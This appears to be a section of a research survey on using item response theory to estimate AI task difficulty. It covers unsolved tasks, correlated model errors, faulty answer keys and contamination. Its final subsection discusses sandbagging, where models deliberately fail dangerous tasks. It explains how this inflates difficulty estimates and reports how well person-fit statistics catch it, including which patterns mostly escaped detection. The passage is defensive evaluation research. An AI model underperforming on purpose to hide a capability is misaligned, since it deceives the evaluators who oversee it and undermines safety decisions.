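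People and machines tend to agree on which tasks in a field are harder when the tasks vary widely in difficulty. In math, both find grade-school word problems easiest, then competition problems, then FrontierMath. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models win over 90% of games at the card game's easiest setting and at most 20% at its hardest. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because a setting that makes the same game harder should lower almost any player's win rate.

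Across fields, machine-derived difficulty and human ratings disagree even when the differences in difficulty are large. For example, METR found a 50-fold gap in time horizons between computer use and other fields, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale at first ranked average people above experts. Fields can also differ in how much they depend on knowledge rather than reasoning, which is probably why difficulty for students matched difficulty for machines less closely on the medical exam than in SAT mathematics.

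The data therefore suggest that human ratings predict which tasks in a field will be harder for models, but only when the tasks are far apart in difficulty. Forecasters can rely on experts who judge that a research problem in mathematics will be harder for a model than school algebra. They should put little weight on the same experts' ranking of two research problems, or on a judgment that a research problem will be harder for a model than a real-time strategy game. For those comparisons, models' passes and failures are better evidence, if any model has passed either task.

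## Estimating the difficulty of tasks that models have not tried or not solved

The tasks that matter most for AI risk have often never been solved by any model, and some have no results at all. A task may be too dangerous to run, such as helping to release a pathogen, or it may cost too much to run repeatedly. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) puts the average cost of testing one AI system on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, and those tasks are short compared with the month-long projects that forecasters would like to study.

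### What a column of failures can show

Suppose a model of ability 2 makes ten independent attempts at a task and fails every time. Under the Rasch formula, the probability of ten failures is

likelihood = (1 − P)^10 = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − difficulty))^10

The probability of the observed failures is 0.1% at a difficulty of 2, 28% at 4, 83% at 6 and 99.7% at 10, and it approaches 100% without reaching it. Because a higher difficulty always fits slightly better, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate.

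The failures set a lower limit on the task's difficulty. The analyst can rule out any difficulty at which ten failures would have had less than a 5% chance. Ten failures have a 5% chance when the model has a 26% chance of success on each attempt, which corresponds to a difficulty of about 3.05. After a hundred failures, the limit rises to about 5.5, where the chance of success is 3%. Neither result gives an upper limit, so the task may be slightly harder than the lower limit or it may be impossible.

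A Bayesian fit gives a finite difficulty estimate, and the table below shows how much of it comes from the prior. Both priors are bell curves centered on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for the narrow prior and 3 for the wide one.

| Failures in a row | Lower limit at 95% confidence | Most probable difficulty, narrow prior | Most probable difficulty, wide prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.05 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
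| 100 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

Switching from the narrow prior to the wide one raises the estimate by about two logits, as much as ninety more failures would. The failures rule out low difficulties, and above that point the analyst gets back roughly the shape of the prior. (New benchmarks, whose difficulty capability indices tend to overestimate, have a milder version of this problem.)

*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, has six tasks that no model solved, including a secret-door puzzle and a warning for racing drivers who go the wrong way. The fit gave all six a difficulty of about 2.3. It also gave them some of the steepest slopes in the benchmark, ranking 6th to 12th of 84, although the results contain no information about how these tasks separate models. The uncertainty ranges for those slopes were about 4.6 times wider than those for other tasks. A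 forecaster who ignored the ranges would expect, without support from the data, that models will master all six tasks suddenly and at about the same time.

Even the lower limit assumes a slope of 1, which we can't check from the failures. With a slope of 0.5, ten failures would put the limit at 4.1, and with a slope of 2 they would put it at 2.5. The limit also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model misreads the instructions in the same way every time, ten failures provide little more evidence than one, and a single failure rules out only difficulties below about −0.9.

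Whether a task counts as unsolved also depends on how much the tester spends on each attempt. Models that all fail a task on a small budget may solve it on a larger one. METR (2026) notes that comparing models at a fixed level of spending becomes less useful when their scores keep rising at high levels of spending.

Some unsolved tasks are broken. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them (cited in Krsteski and Meyer, 2026, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*). A forecaster who treated failures on the faulty tasks as a sign of difficulty would have underestimated how close the models were to mastering such work.

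### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

If a task's difficulty can't be estimated from its own results, similar tasks that models have passed may help. An analyst describes each task by a list of features, estimates how those features relate to difficulty on tasks with known results, and uses that relationship to predict the difficulty of a new task. *BRIDGE*, which left out the Cybench challenges that no model had solved, mentions this approach as a way to reduce the number of attempts needed.

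In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) predicted the difficulty of test questions from their text, using results from 172 language models on 22 datasets. Llama 3 8B turned each question into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its content, and a linear formula predicted the difficulty from those numbers. The predicted difficulties accounted for the models' passes and failures about as well as difficulties estimated directly from the results, even on questions not used to fit the formula.

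Those held-out questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the formula had already been trained on many similar ones. Truong and colleagues also removed every question on which all the models had the same result, so the experiment included no question that every model had failed. It therefore shows that predictions from a question's text can replace expensive testing for questions of a familiar kind.

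Ge and colleagues studied longer coding tasks attempted by AI agents. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. The researchers estimated the model's and the scaffold's abilities separately, then added them. For each task, they gave a language model the problem statement, the state of the code, the tests and the known solution, and had it rate the task on 15 fixed criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it required. They also computed embeddings.

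They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every success above every failure gives 1. In one experiment they held out random tasks from a benchmark, and in another they held out a whole benchmark and trained on three others.

| Held-out tasks | Using only the agent's or model's average success rate | Using task features | Using the held-out results themselves |
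|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Random tasks from SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Random tasks from GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The last column shows the best result that this kind of model could achieve. On the unseen benchmarks, the features closed a little under 40% of the gap between the simple guess and that best result. Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate.

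Of these experiments, the one on GSO comes closest to predicting difficulty beyond the training data. GSO tasks require an agent to speed up a program until it runs at least 95% as fast as an expert's version, and Ge and colleagues consider the benchmark very challenging. But the training benchmarks also contained hard tasks, and AUC can't be used to check the predictions for tasks that no agent solved. Those tasks contribute only failures, so a formula can greatly overestimate their difficulty without lowering its AUC.

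Another concern is that the ratings rely on known solutions. When Ge and colleagues withheld them, the AUC of the ratings on random GSO tasks fell from 0.774 to 0.728, not much better than the 0.710 they got from the problem statement alone. Benchmark tasks come with solutions because people have already solved them, but a forecaster estimating how hard it is to find an undiscovered flaw in a browser has no solution to use.

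Krsteski and Meyer show that AUC also makes these predictions look better than they are. They collected the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and gave every task the same difficulty. The AUC was still 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although this doesn't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones within a benchmark.

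They therefore compared the predicted order of the tasks within each benchmark with the order estimated from results. For most of their features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote reasoning about the task without attempting it. The researchers then computed an embedding of this reasoning and measured the uncertainty in smaller language models' predictions of each next word in it.

| Features | Rank correlation, new tasks from known benchmarks | Rank correlation, unseen benchmarks |
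|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| One small model's uncertainty | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features together | 0.399 | 0.225 |

In a variant of this test, the full set of features picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark about 68% of the time, or about 60% if the benchmark was new, compared with 50% for random guessing. These correlations are no higher than many of those between human ratings and machine-derived difficulty within a single test, possibly also because the tasks in one benchmark cover a limited range of difficulty.

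The predictions may be more useful for finding faulty tasks. Krsteski and Meyer looked at a task OpenAI had flagged, whose description left out necessary information. The features suggested average difficulty for SWE-bench Verified, but agents succeeded only 9% of the time. A large gap like this is a reason to inspect a task before treating it as a measure of what AI can't do, but it is weak evidence of a fault on its own because the predictions are often wrong.

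### Predicting a new model's results on old tasks

When a test is too costly or dangerous to repeat, the forecaster may still have results from earlier models. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called WILD to study how well such results predict a new model's performance. It records whether each of 65 models passed each of 109,564 items. The items belong to 163 groups that the researchers call tasks, such as MMLU's questions on world religions.

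They fitted a version of item response theory that gives each model a general ability and three more specific ones. Fifty-five models supplied the item difficulties, and the other ten served as new models. A program chose 16 items for each new model, one at a time, and used the answers to predict its accuracy on 112 groups of items from which it had seen nothing. The average error was less than 7 percentage points. After 128 items it was less than 6. Choosing items that were cheap as well as informative cut the amount of text needed to get below 7 points from 141,000 tokens to 22,000. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

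These groups were unseen only for the new models. The other 55 models had answered every item in them, and the method needed those answers to determine the items' difficulties. The researchers also divided the models at random, so the new ones were on average no more capable than the rest, and they left explicit reasoning models out of the main analysis. The experiment did not test items harder than those in the training data.

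The method could still let developers avoid some risky tests. If earlier models have taken a test with dangerous content, a developer could estimate a new model's score from a few harmless items. But an average error of 7 points is large for a test on which earlier models scored 1% or 2%. A rise to 8% could be the first sign of a dangerous capability, and a developer relying on the estimate might miss it.

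### Asking models which problem is harder

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, propose a method for problems that neither people nor machines can solve. They show a language model two problems and ask which is more difficult, without solving either. After many such comparisons, they use the Bradley-Terry formula to give each problem a score:

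chance that problem A is judged harder = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the Rasch formula with a second problem in place of the test taker. It doesn't require comparing every pair of problems. For 1,876 algebra problems from mathematics competitions, 36 comparisons per problem were enough. That is 33,768 comparisons in total, whereas comparing every pair would take almost 1.8 million.

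Comparing problems in pairs seems to work better than rating them one at a time. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier study of reading questions in which ChatGPT-3.5's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.404 with the questions' levels, compared with 0.183 for its separate ratings.

Forecasters need to know whether the comparisons measure difficulty for humans or for models. On the algebra problems, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.80 when OpenAI's o3 made the comparisons and at 0.82 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did, though some of the "human" ratings came from GPT-4o, which imitated examples rated by people. The scores' correlations with o3's and Gemini's actual failures were only 0.24 and 0.22.

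Part of that difference is unavoidable. o3 solved 83.5% of the problems, and a list of mostly passes can't correlate perfectly with a continuous score. If the scores follow a bell curve, even a perfect ranking would have a correlation of only about 0.67. The actual correlation is about a third of that, so the comparisons mostly reproduce human judgment.

Ballon and colleagues describe their method as the only one currently suitable for unsolvable problems, but they did not test it on any. Leading models did well on all three of their datasets. The scores clearly separated the easiest tier of competition problems from the hardest. This is useful for telling very hard problems from easy ones, but human ratings already do that fairly well, and a forecaster usually has to compare problems that are all very hard.

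### Splitting a task into steps

Partial progress can provide evidence of a task's difficulty before any model completes it. For example, a hypothetical task might have four steps, each of difficulty 4. A model of ability 2 has a 12% chance of passing each step, so if the steps are independent, it has about a one in 5,000 chance of completing all four. Ten attempts at the whole task would almost certainly all fail. Ten attempts at each step, with the earlier steps already completed, should produce about five passes in forty, which is enough for a rough estimate of the steps' difficulty.

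The analyst can then calculate that a model needs an ability of about 5.7 to have an even chance of completing the whole task. The average and hardest steps both have a difficulty of 4, so using either as the task's difficulty would underestimate it.

The calculation depends heavily on the steps being independent. Suppose all four steps require the same insight, so that an attempt passes all of them or none. The model's chance on the whole task is then 12%, almost 600 times higher, and the ability needed for an even chance is only 4. Item response theory makes the same assumption of independence, but as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out, two items may both depend on some further factor. Entering the steps of a task as separate items, as *BRIDGE* did with entries and medals in MLE-bench, ignores this possibility.

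Researchers at Google DeepMind divided dangerous tasks into steps, called milestones, to estimate the chance that a model could complete tasks it almost never completes. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examined this method and found that its estimates varied less than those from running the whole task. However, on many realistic tasks it underestimated how often models succeed, which is a worse error than overestimating when the capability is dangerous. A related method, which uses human guidance as a stand-in for the model's own performance, underestimated success on every task, and by more.

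The strength of the evidence from a set of failures also depends on what happens after a failed step. In one of the DeepMind tests, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many such attempts a model with this record could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

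| What a failure does | Attempts covered |
|---|---|
| Sends the model back to the start | 169 by a formula, 185 by a computer-assisted proof |
| Leaves completed milestones in place | 10 |

If a task has four milestones and any failure erases all progress, the model needs four successes in a row. With B attempts and a small chance p of passing each milestone, its chance of finishing is roughly B × p⁴. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is roughly (B × p)⁴ / 24, which grows much faster with the number of attempts. An AI agent that can save its work is closer to the case where progress is kept.

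Both figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that a model in real use never has a better chance at a milestone than it had in the test, whatever has happened before. The second is that it can't skip a milestone or find another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test doesn't check the first assumption. A shared cause of success, such as the single insight in the example above, would make it false. Even if both assumptions hold, the result applies only to the model tested and doesn't show how much more capable a later model would have to be to succeed.

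Partial credit lets the fit include incomplete successes. Each attempt gets a score such as 0, 1, 2 or 3 instead of a pass or a failure, and each move from one score to the next has its own difficulty. Ge and colleagues suggest adding this to their method, which so far handles only passes and failures. If some models score 2 on a hacking task but none scores 3, the fit can estimate the difficulty of the first two moves, which shows that models are making progress. The last move still has only failures, so the fit can't set an upper limit on its difficulty, as with pass/fail scoring. To estimate it, a forecaster has to start models from a completed second stage or assume that the last stage resembles the others.

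### Whether human judgment comes back

Feature-based prediction still uses human judgment, but relies on it less than direct expert ratings do. People wrote the 15 criteria that Ge and colleagues used. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) predicts agents' success from measurable properties of the code, the solution and the prompt, drawn from earlier research on what makes code changes complex and how programmers navigate software. In both cases, however, the agents' results determine how much weight each feature gets. If people wrongly believe that specialist knowledge makes a task hard for machines, the fit can give that feature little weight.

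The fit can't correct for a feature that nobody included. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes an experiment in which one team designed artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and another team tried to infer these from test results. One agent understood that hidden objects still exist, but only in tasks where the object was under a cup. The second team's model had no feature for the type of task, so it wrongly estimated that the agent lacked the ability altogether and also had trouble with platforms.

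Embeddings avoid a hand-picked list, but in Krsteski and Meyer's experiment they were almost useless for predicting difficulty on unseen benchmarks. They did better in Ge and colleagues' experiment, but still slightly worse than ratings on the human-written criteria. A small model's uncertainty also requires little human judgment and transferred better than embeddings, but its correlation of 0.137 is too low to be much use alone.

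*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) calculates difficulty from the items themselves, so an item can be rated before any person or machine has solved it. It uses a mathematical measure of complexity called Kt. In general, Kt combines the length of a program that produces a pattern with the time the program takes to run. This method suits abstract problems designed for it, but it is hard to see how anyone would calculate the Kt of breaking into a company's network.

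For real tasks, a forecaster has to assume that the features that made earlier tasks hard will affect harder tasks in the same way. An analyst could test this assumption on old results by hiding those of every model released after a certain date, predicting the difficulty of the tasks that all earlier models had failed, and checking whether later models solved them in the predicted order. The tests run by Truong, Ge, Krumdick, Ballon and their colleagues were all easier than this one.

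## What goes wrong when language models are the test takers

Item response theory works best when many test takers answer independently, try their best and differ mainly in one ability. Language models violate all these conditions, sometimes badly enough to change which tasks look hard.

### Few models, unevenly spread

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used simulated results, so they knew the true abilities and difficulties. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated response matrices under three common versions of item response theory. They compared four ways of fitting the models: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network. In total, they covered 18,000 combinations of conditions.

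Classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle that many items sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models, or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

Items whose difficulty falls in a gap between the models' abilities are hard to tell apart. Suppose half the models have an ability of −2 and the other half 2, and two items with a slope of 4 have difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5. Nearly every weak model fails both items and nearly every strong model passes both, so the results can't show which item is harder. The same problem arises at the frontier. If the best model has an ability of 4 and the next best 1, an item that only the best model passed could have a difficulty almost anywhere between 1 and 4.

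In both cases the formula can predict the existing models' results very well and still get the difficulties wrong, so good predictions for those models are only weak evidence that the difficulties are right.

Slope estimates are especially unreliable. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, a group of independent researchers and UK AI Security Institute staff, collected results from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They split the models randomly in half, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the steepest slopes in the first half. In the second half, those items' slopes were on average only 28% as steep on AdvBench and 38% as steep on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Priors that discourage extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. A forecaster who used the original slopes would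 have expected models to go from failing to passing much too suddenly.

Running each model on an item several times also makes the difficulty estimate more precise. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used only 12 models for most of the 25 benchmarks they studied. They chose models with a wide range of ability, fitted the one-parameter formula, and ran each model on an item up to 32 times. With 12 models, one attempt per model would give a standard error of at least 0.58 logits, and 32 attempts per model would give at least 0.10. But the extra attempts only improve the estimate of how hard the item is for those 12 models.

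Difficulty estimates can depend more on which models are included than on how many. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted the two-parameter formula to 1,000 open-weight models on all 14,042 MMLU questions. When they divided the models randomly into two halves, the two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.992. When they compared 99 early models, such as Llama 2, with 606 more recent ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2, the correlation was only 0.832. Sampling error alone would have given 0.967, so the relative difficulty of the questions had changed somewhat between generations. The lower correlation is the relevant one for forecasters, because they apply difficulties from today's models to the next generation. They should refit the difficulties whenever new models come out.

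### More than one ability

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analyzed 1,348 models on 5,761 BBH items. A version of Phi-3-mini and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 14 correct answers, yet on 2,158 items (37%) one was right and the other wrong. Chance could produce this much disagreement even if the items all measured a single ability. Two models that each had a 56% chance of answering each item correctly would disagree on about 49% of them.

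Better evidence comes from patterns in the disagreements. To find them, Luo and colleagues added a term to the Rasch formula:

log odds of passing = ability − difficulty − distance

Each model and each item has a position on a two-dimensional map. A model is closer to the items on which it does better than its ability and their difficulty would predict.

On several tasks, items with the same correct answer ended up with similar difficulty estimates. Web of Lies, for example, consists of yes-or-no questions. One model passed all 122 items whose answer was "yes" and failed all 128 whose answer was "no", and another did the reverse. Each model presumably gave one answer to every question. The Rasch formula would give them similar, middling abilities on this task, although neither showed any sign of being able to do it.

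The researchers then estimated how much each model gained or lost from such preferences. Removing these gains and losses moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. But such corrections can make a ranking worse. In a separate experiment with 17 models, the researchers scored answers by their labels, such as A or B, and then removed the label effects. The ranking's correlation with one based on the full text of the answers fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

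Changing the test is safer than correcting the scores afterwards. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models with the answer options in rotated positions. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation, the remaining pattern was barely significant. It seemed to come from Llama-3.2-1B and two pairs of nearly identical models.

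A single ability can also fail to explain models' scores for reasons other than the answer format. *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, gives each model several abilities and estimates how strongly each question depends on each of them. Ai2 applied it to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Ai2 found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety. The table shows the absolute correlation between each ability and the scores on some of the benchmarks.

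| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| BBH (tasks chosen as hard for language models) | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak (attempts to get around safeguards) | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |

People usually count BBQ as a safety benchmark, but its questions also require a model to keep track of who did what, and its scores followed reasoning. (Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, fell as reasoning rose, because the benchmark counts a failure to provide the knowledge as the desired result.)

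BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of hidden results, compared with 70% for a method that assumed a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. The higher score doesn't show that the second ability helped, because the simpler method also ignored differences in difficulty between questions. Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks could produce different abilities, and that all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier.

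Even safety benchmarks measure more than one ability. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed only safety benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that looked harmful, so models that passed one benchmark often failed another. If an analyst puts such tests on the same scale as capability tests, the difficulty estimates will be hard to interpret.

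For capability tests alone, one scale is a much better approximation. Paquin and Jain estimated one ability for MMLU's science and mathematics questions and another for the rest, and the two correlated at 0.965. The errors of capability indices on individual benchmarks likewise suggest that secondary abilities have real but smaller effects than the general one.

Abilities can correlate highly even when there are differences on individual questions. Paquin and Jain also compared model families at the same overall ability and found that between 30% and 45% of MMLU questions were noticeably easier or harder for Mixtral, Solar or Yi models than for Llama models. A forecaster interested in one developer's models should therefore check whether the relevant tasks are as difficult for that developer's earlier models as for everyone else's.

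### Shared training and shared mistakes

A hundred models provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated test takers would, because many models have common origins. Only 869 of the 1,000 models in Paquin and Jain's data were distinct, and those were built from 50 combinations of model family and size. Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which is called distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found traces of DeepSeek-R1 in two models distilled from it and in all twelve tested models that other developers had built on those two. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports that distillation moved a Llama-based model's answers toward those of DeepSeek-V3, although the two shared no weights.

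Models that aren't obviously related also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at MMLU questions that two models both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. Across 71 models, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

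Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, converted such correlations into an effective number of models:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

One study examined language models acting as judges, which decide which of two responses is better. The errors of ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the correlation was 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

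The formula puts a ceiling on what more models can add:

| Average correlation | 10 models | 100 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

With a correlation of 0.05 between models' results, a hundred models provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. For an item that each model has an even chance of passing, the standard error of the difficulty estimate then rises from 0.2 logits to about 0.5.

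The measured correlations can't be used directly in this calculation. Two models may fail the same items simply because those items are hard, and item response theory already accounts for that. The calculation should use the correlation that remains after adjusting for ability and difficulty. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between leading models stayed at 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

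That adjustment may have been too weak, because it used difficulty for open-weight models. On the first dataset, the errors of leading and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, although their error rates allowed a correlation of up to about 0.5. The questions that were hard for weaker judges were evidently not the ones hard for stronger judges. This is a reason to be wary of estimating difficulty from weak models, though the concern may be smaller for forecasters. Judging responses differs from carrying out tasks, and performance on METR's tasks, which cover a much wider range of difficulty, had an average correlation of 0.73 between models.

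Correlated failures also affect how to interpret tasks that no model has solved. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 leading models. On open-ended mathematics and coding problems, and on GPQA science questions without answer options, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs would suggest. Failure by all 67 models is therefore weaker evidence of extreme difficulty than it appears. When the same GPQA questions came with answer options, almost every one was answered correctly by at least one model.

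An analyst can reduce the problem by removing duplicates, keeping one or two models from each family, and checking whether leaving out a whole family changes the difficulties. Including models of different strengths also helps. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

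A mistake in the answer key makes a question look hard, because good models give the right answer and are marked wrong. Other researchers had checked 5,984 of the MMLU questions that Paquin and Jain used and found faults in 374 of them. The faulty questions had an average estimated difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the sound ones. A forecaster looking for the hardest tasks in a benchmark will therefore find a disproportionate number of faulty ones.

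Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, looked for weak items on a larger scale, using a neural network to estimate four parameters (difficulty, slope, guessing floor and ceiling) for each of 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They found that many benchmarks were saturated or contained too few hard items. They also suspected that GSM8K questions had leaked into training data, because their guessing floors were high. GSM8K asks for a number instead of offering options, so a weak model should rarely guess correctly.

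These results are more useful for whole benchmarks than for single items, because the study used only 12 models, and no method can reliably estimate an item's four parameters from twelve passes and failures. If each model either passes or fails an item once, there are only 4,096 possible sets of results, so at least nine tenths of the items must have had the same results as some other item.

Leaked questions, a problem known as contamination, seem easier than they are, which is the opposite of the effect of wrong answer keys. Suppose twenty models of ability 0 try a question of difficulty 3, which each would normally have a 5% chance of passing. If ten of them have memorized the answer, about half of the twenty will pass, and the question's estimated difficulty will fall to about −0.1. A forecaster who assumes that similar but unpublished tasks are equally easy will expect models to master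 them sooner than they actually will.

Leaked questions could also explain part of the difference between early and recent models on MMLU, since newer models have had more opportunity to train on them. Testers can check for this by estimating difficulty using only models that predate the benchmark, or by rewriting the questions and seeing whether the models still answer them correctly. Both checks need results for individual questions, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish these so that others can look for contamination and faulty items.

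### The other items, the prompt and the budget

A task's estimated difficulty also depends on the other tasks in the table. Suppose a model is excellent at programming and average at mathematics, and it passes a task in five out of ten attempts, so the task's estimated difficulty equals the model's estimated ability. That ability, and therefore the task's difficulty, might be 2 if most of the other tasks are programming problems but 0 if most are mathematics problems, even though the model's results on this task are the same.

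Sun and colleagues rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark to run from 0 to 1. This makes it easy to see how a benchmark's items are distributed, but a difficulty of 0.9 on a school test can't be compared with a difficulty of 0.9 on an olympiad test.

Their results show large gaps between items on many of these scales. The five largest gaps on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, cover half the range. HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 items, has a single gap that covers a sixth of its range. A model can improve considerably within such a gap while its score hardly changes, and a forecaster might mistake this for a pause in progress.

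To fill the gaps, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing items until they reached the desired difficulty. Adding three items to a benchmark reduced the combined size of its three largest gaps by 21–39%. They placed each new item on the old scale by running the models on it and estimating only its difficulty, keeping the models' abilities fixed. Forecasters could place a new task on an existing scale in the same way, as long as some models sometimes pass it.

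Test conditions also affect the results. Earlier studies that Paquin and Jain cite found that models' rankings on MMLU can change with the prompt template or the order of the answer options. On tasks that require many steps, the Stanford AIMS Lab treats a model and its scaffold together as the test taker, because the scaffold's tools and error recovery contribute substantially to the result.

If a better scaffold raises the log odds of success equally on every task, it has the same effect as a rise in ability, and the differences in difficulty between tasks stay the same. But a calculator makes long multiplication much easier and doesn't help with a question about poetry, so it can change which of the two is harder. Difficulties estimated without a tool can therefore put tasks in the wrong order for models that have it.

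A larger budget can change difficulty just as much. Suppose a model has a 12% chance of passing a task on one attempt. If it can make ten independent attempts, and a program can recognize a correct solution, its chance rises to 72%. The task has become about three logits easier without any change in the model. (Measured effects of larger budgets are especially important in cybersecurity.)

The remedy is to record the tools, prompt and budget with each result, and to treat the same model under different conditions as different test takers. Ge and colleagues estimate separate abilities for models and scaffolds, which requires fewer results but assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally. Testers should also vary the prompt between attempts. Ali found no detectable pattern in the questions a model got right together when its answers were drawn independently, but a pattern appeared when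 all the questions in a run shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt.

### Models that fail on purpose

All the estimates so far assume that a model passes a task if it can. But a model might fail deliberately (known as sandbagging), for example because its developer has trained or instructed it to hide a dangerous skill.

If a model underperforms equally on every task, its ability estimate will be too low, but the order of the tasks by difficulty may hardly change. Forecasters have a bigger problem if strong models fail only the dangerous tasks. Suppose ten models of ability 0 and ten of ability 3 try a dangerous task of difficulty 2. Normally, about one of the weaker models and seven of the stronger ones would pass. If all the stronger models fail on purpose, the Rasch estimate of the task's difficulty rises from 2 to about 5. The task then appears well beyond the best models,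 although they could already do it most of the time.

A negative slope for such a task is one warning sign. An analyst can also look at each model's pattern of results. For example, if a model of ability 0 attempts two items with difficulties of −2 and 2, it has a 78% chance of passing the easy item and failing the hard one, and a 1.4% chance of the reverse. Both results give a score of one out of two, but the second is about 55 times less likely. A person-fit statistic extends this comparison to a whole test and measures how unusual a model's passes and failures are for its estimated ability.

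Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on HarmBench. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item, only in the category of harmful request where the models were weakest, or only when a certain phrase appeared. They set the threshold so that the statistic would flag 10% of models behaving normally.

| When the model was more cautious | Runs flagged by the person-fit statistic |
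|---|---|
| On every item | 35% |
| Only in its weakest category | 90% |
| Only when the phrase appeared | 97% |

The statistic missed most of the models that changed their behavior everywhere, because their results looked like those of a consistently cautious model. A second test caught 84% of these by comparing each model's ability on 40 items with its earlier ability. Together, the two tests detected 94–97% of the runs in every condition.

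The experiment is only indirect evidence about hidden capabilities, because the models were pretending to be safer, which raises the score on this benchmark, while a model hiding a skill would lower its score. The models were also following a simple instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a scheming model that varied its answers more cleverly might be harder to catch. The second test needs an honest earlier result, which a newly trained model does not have.

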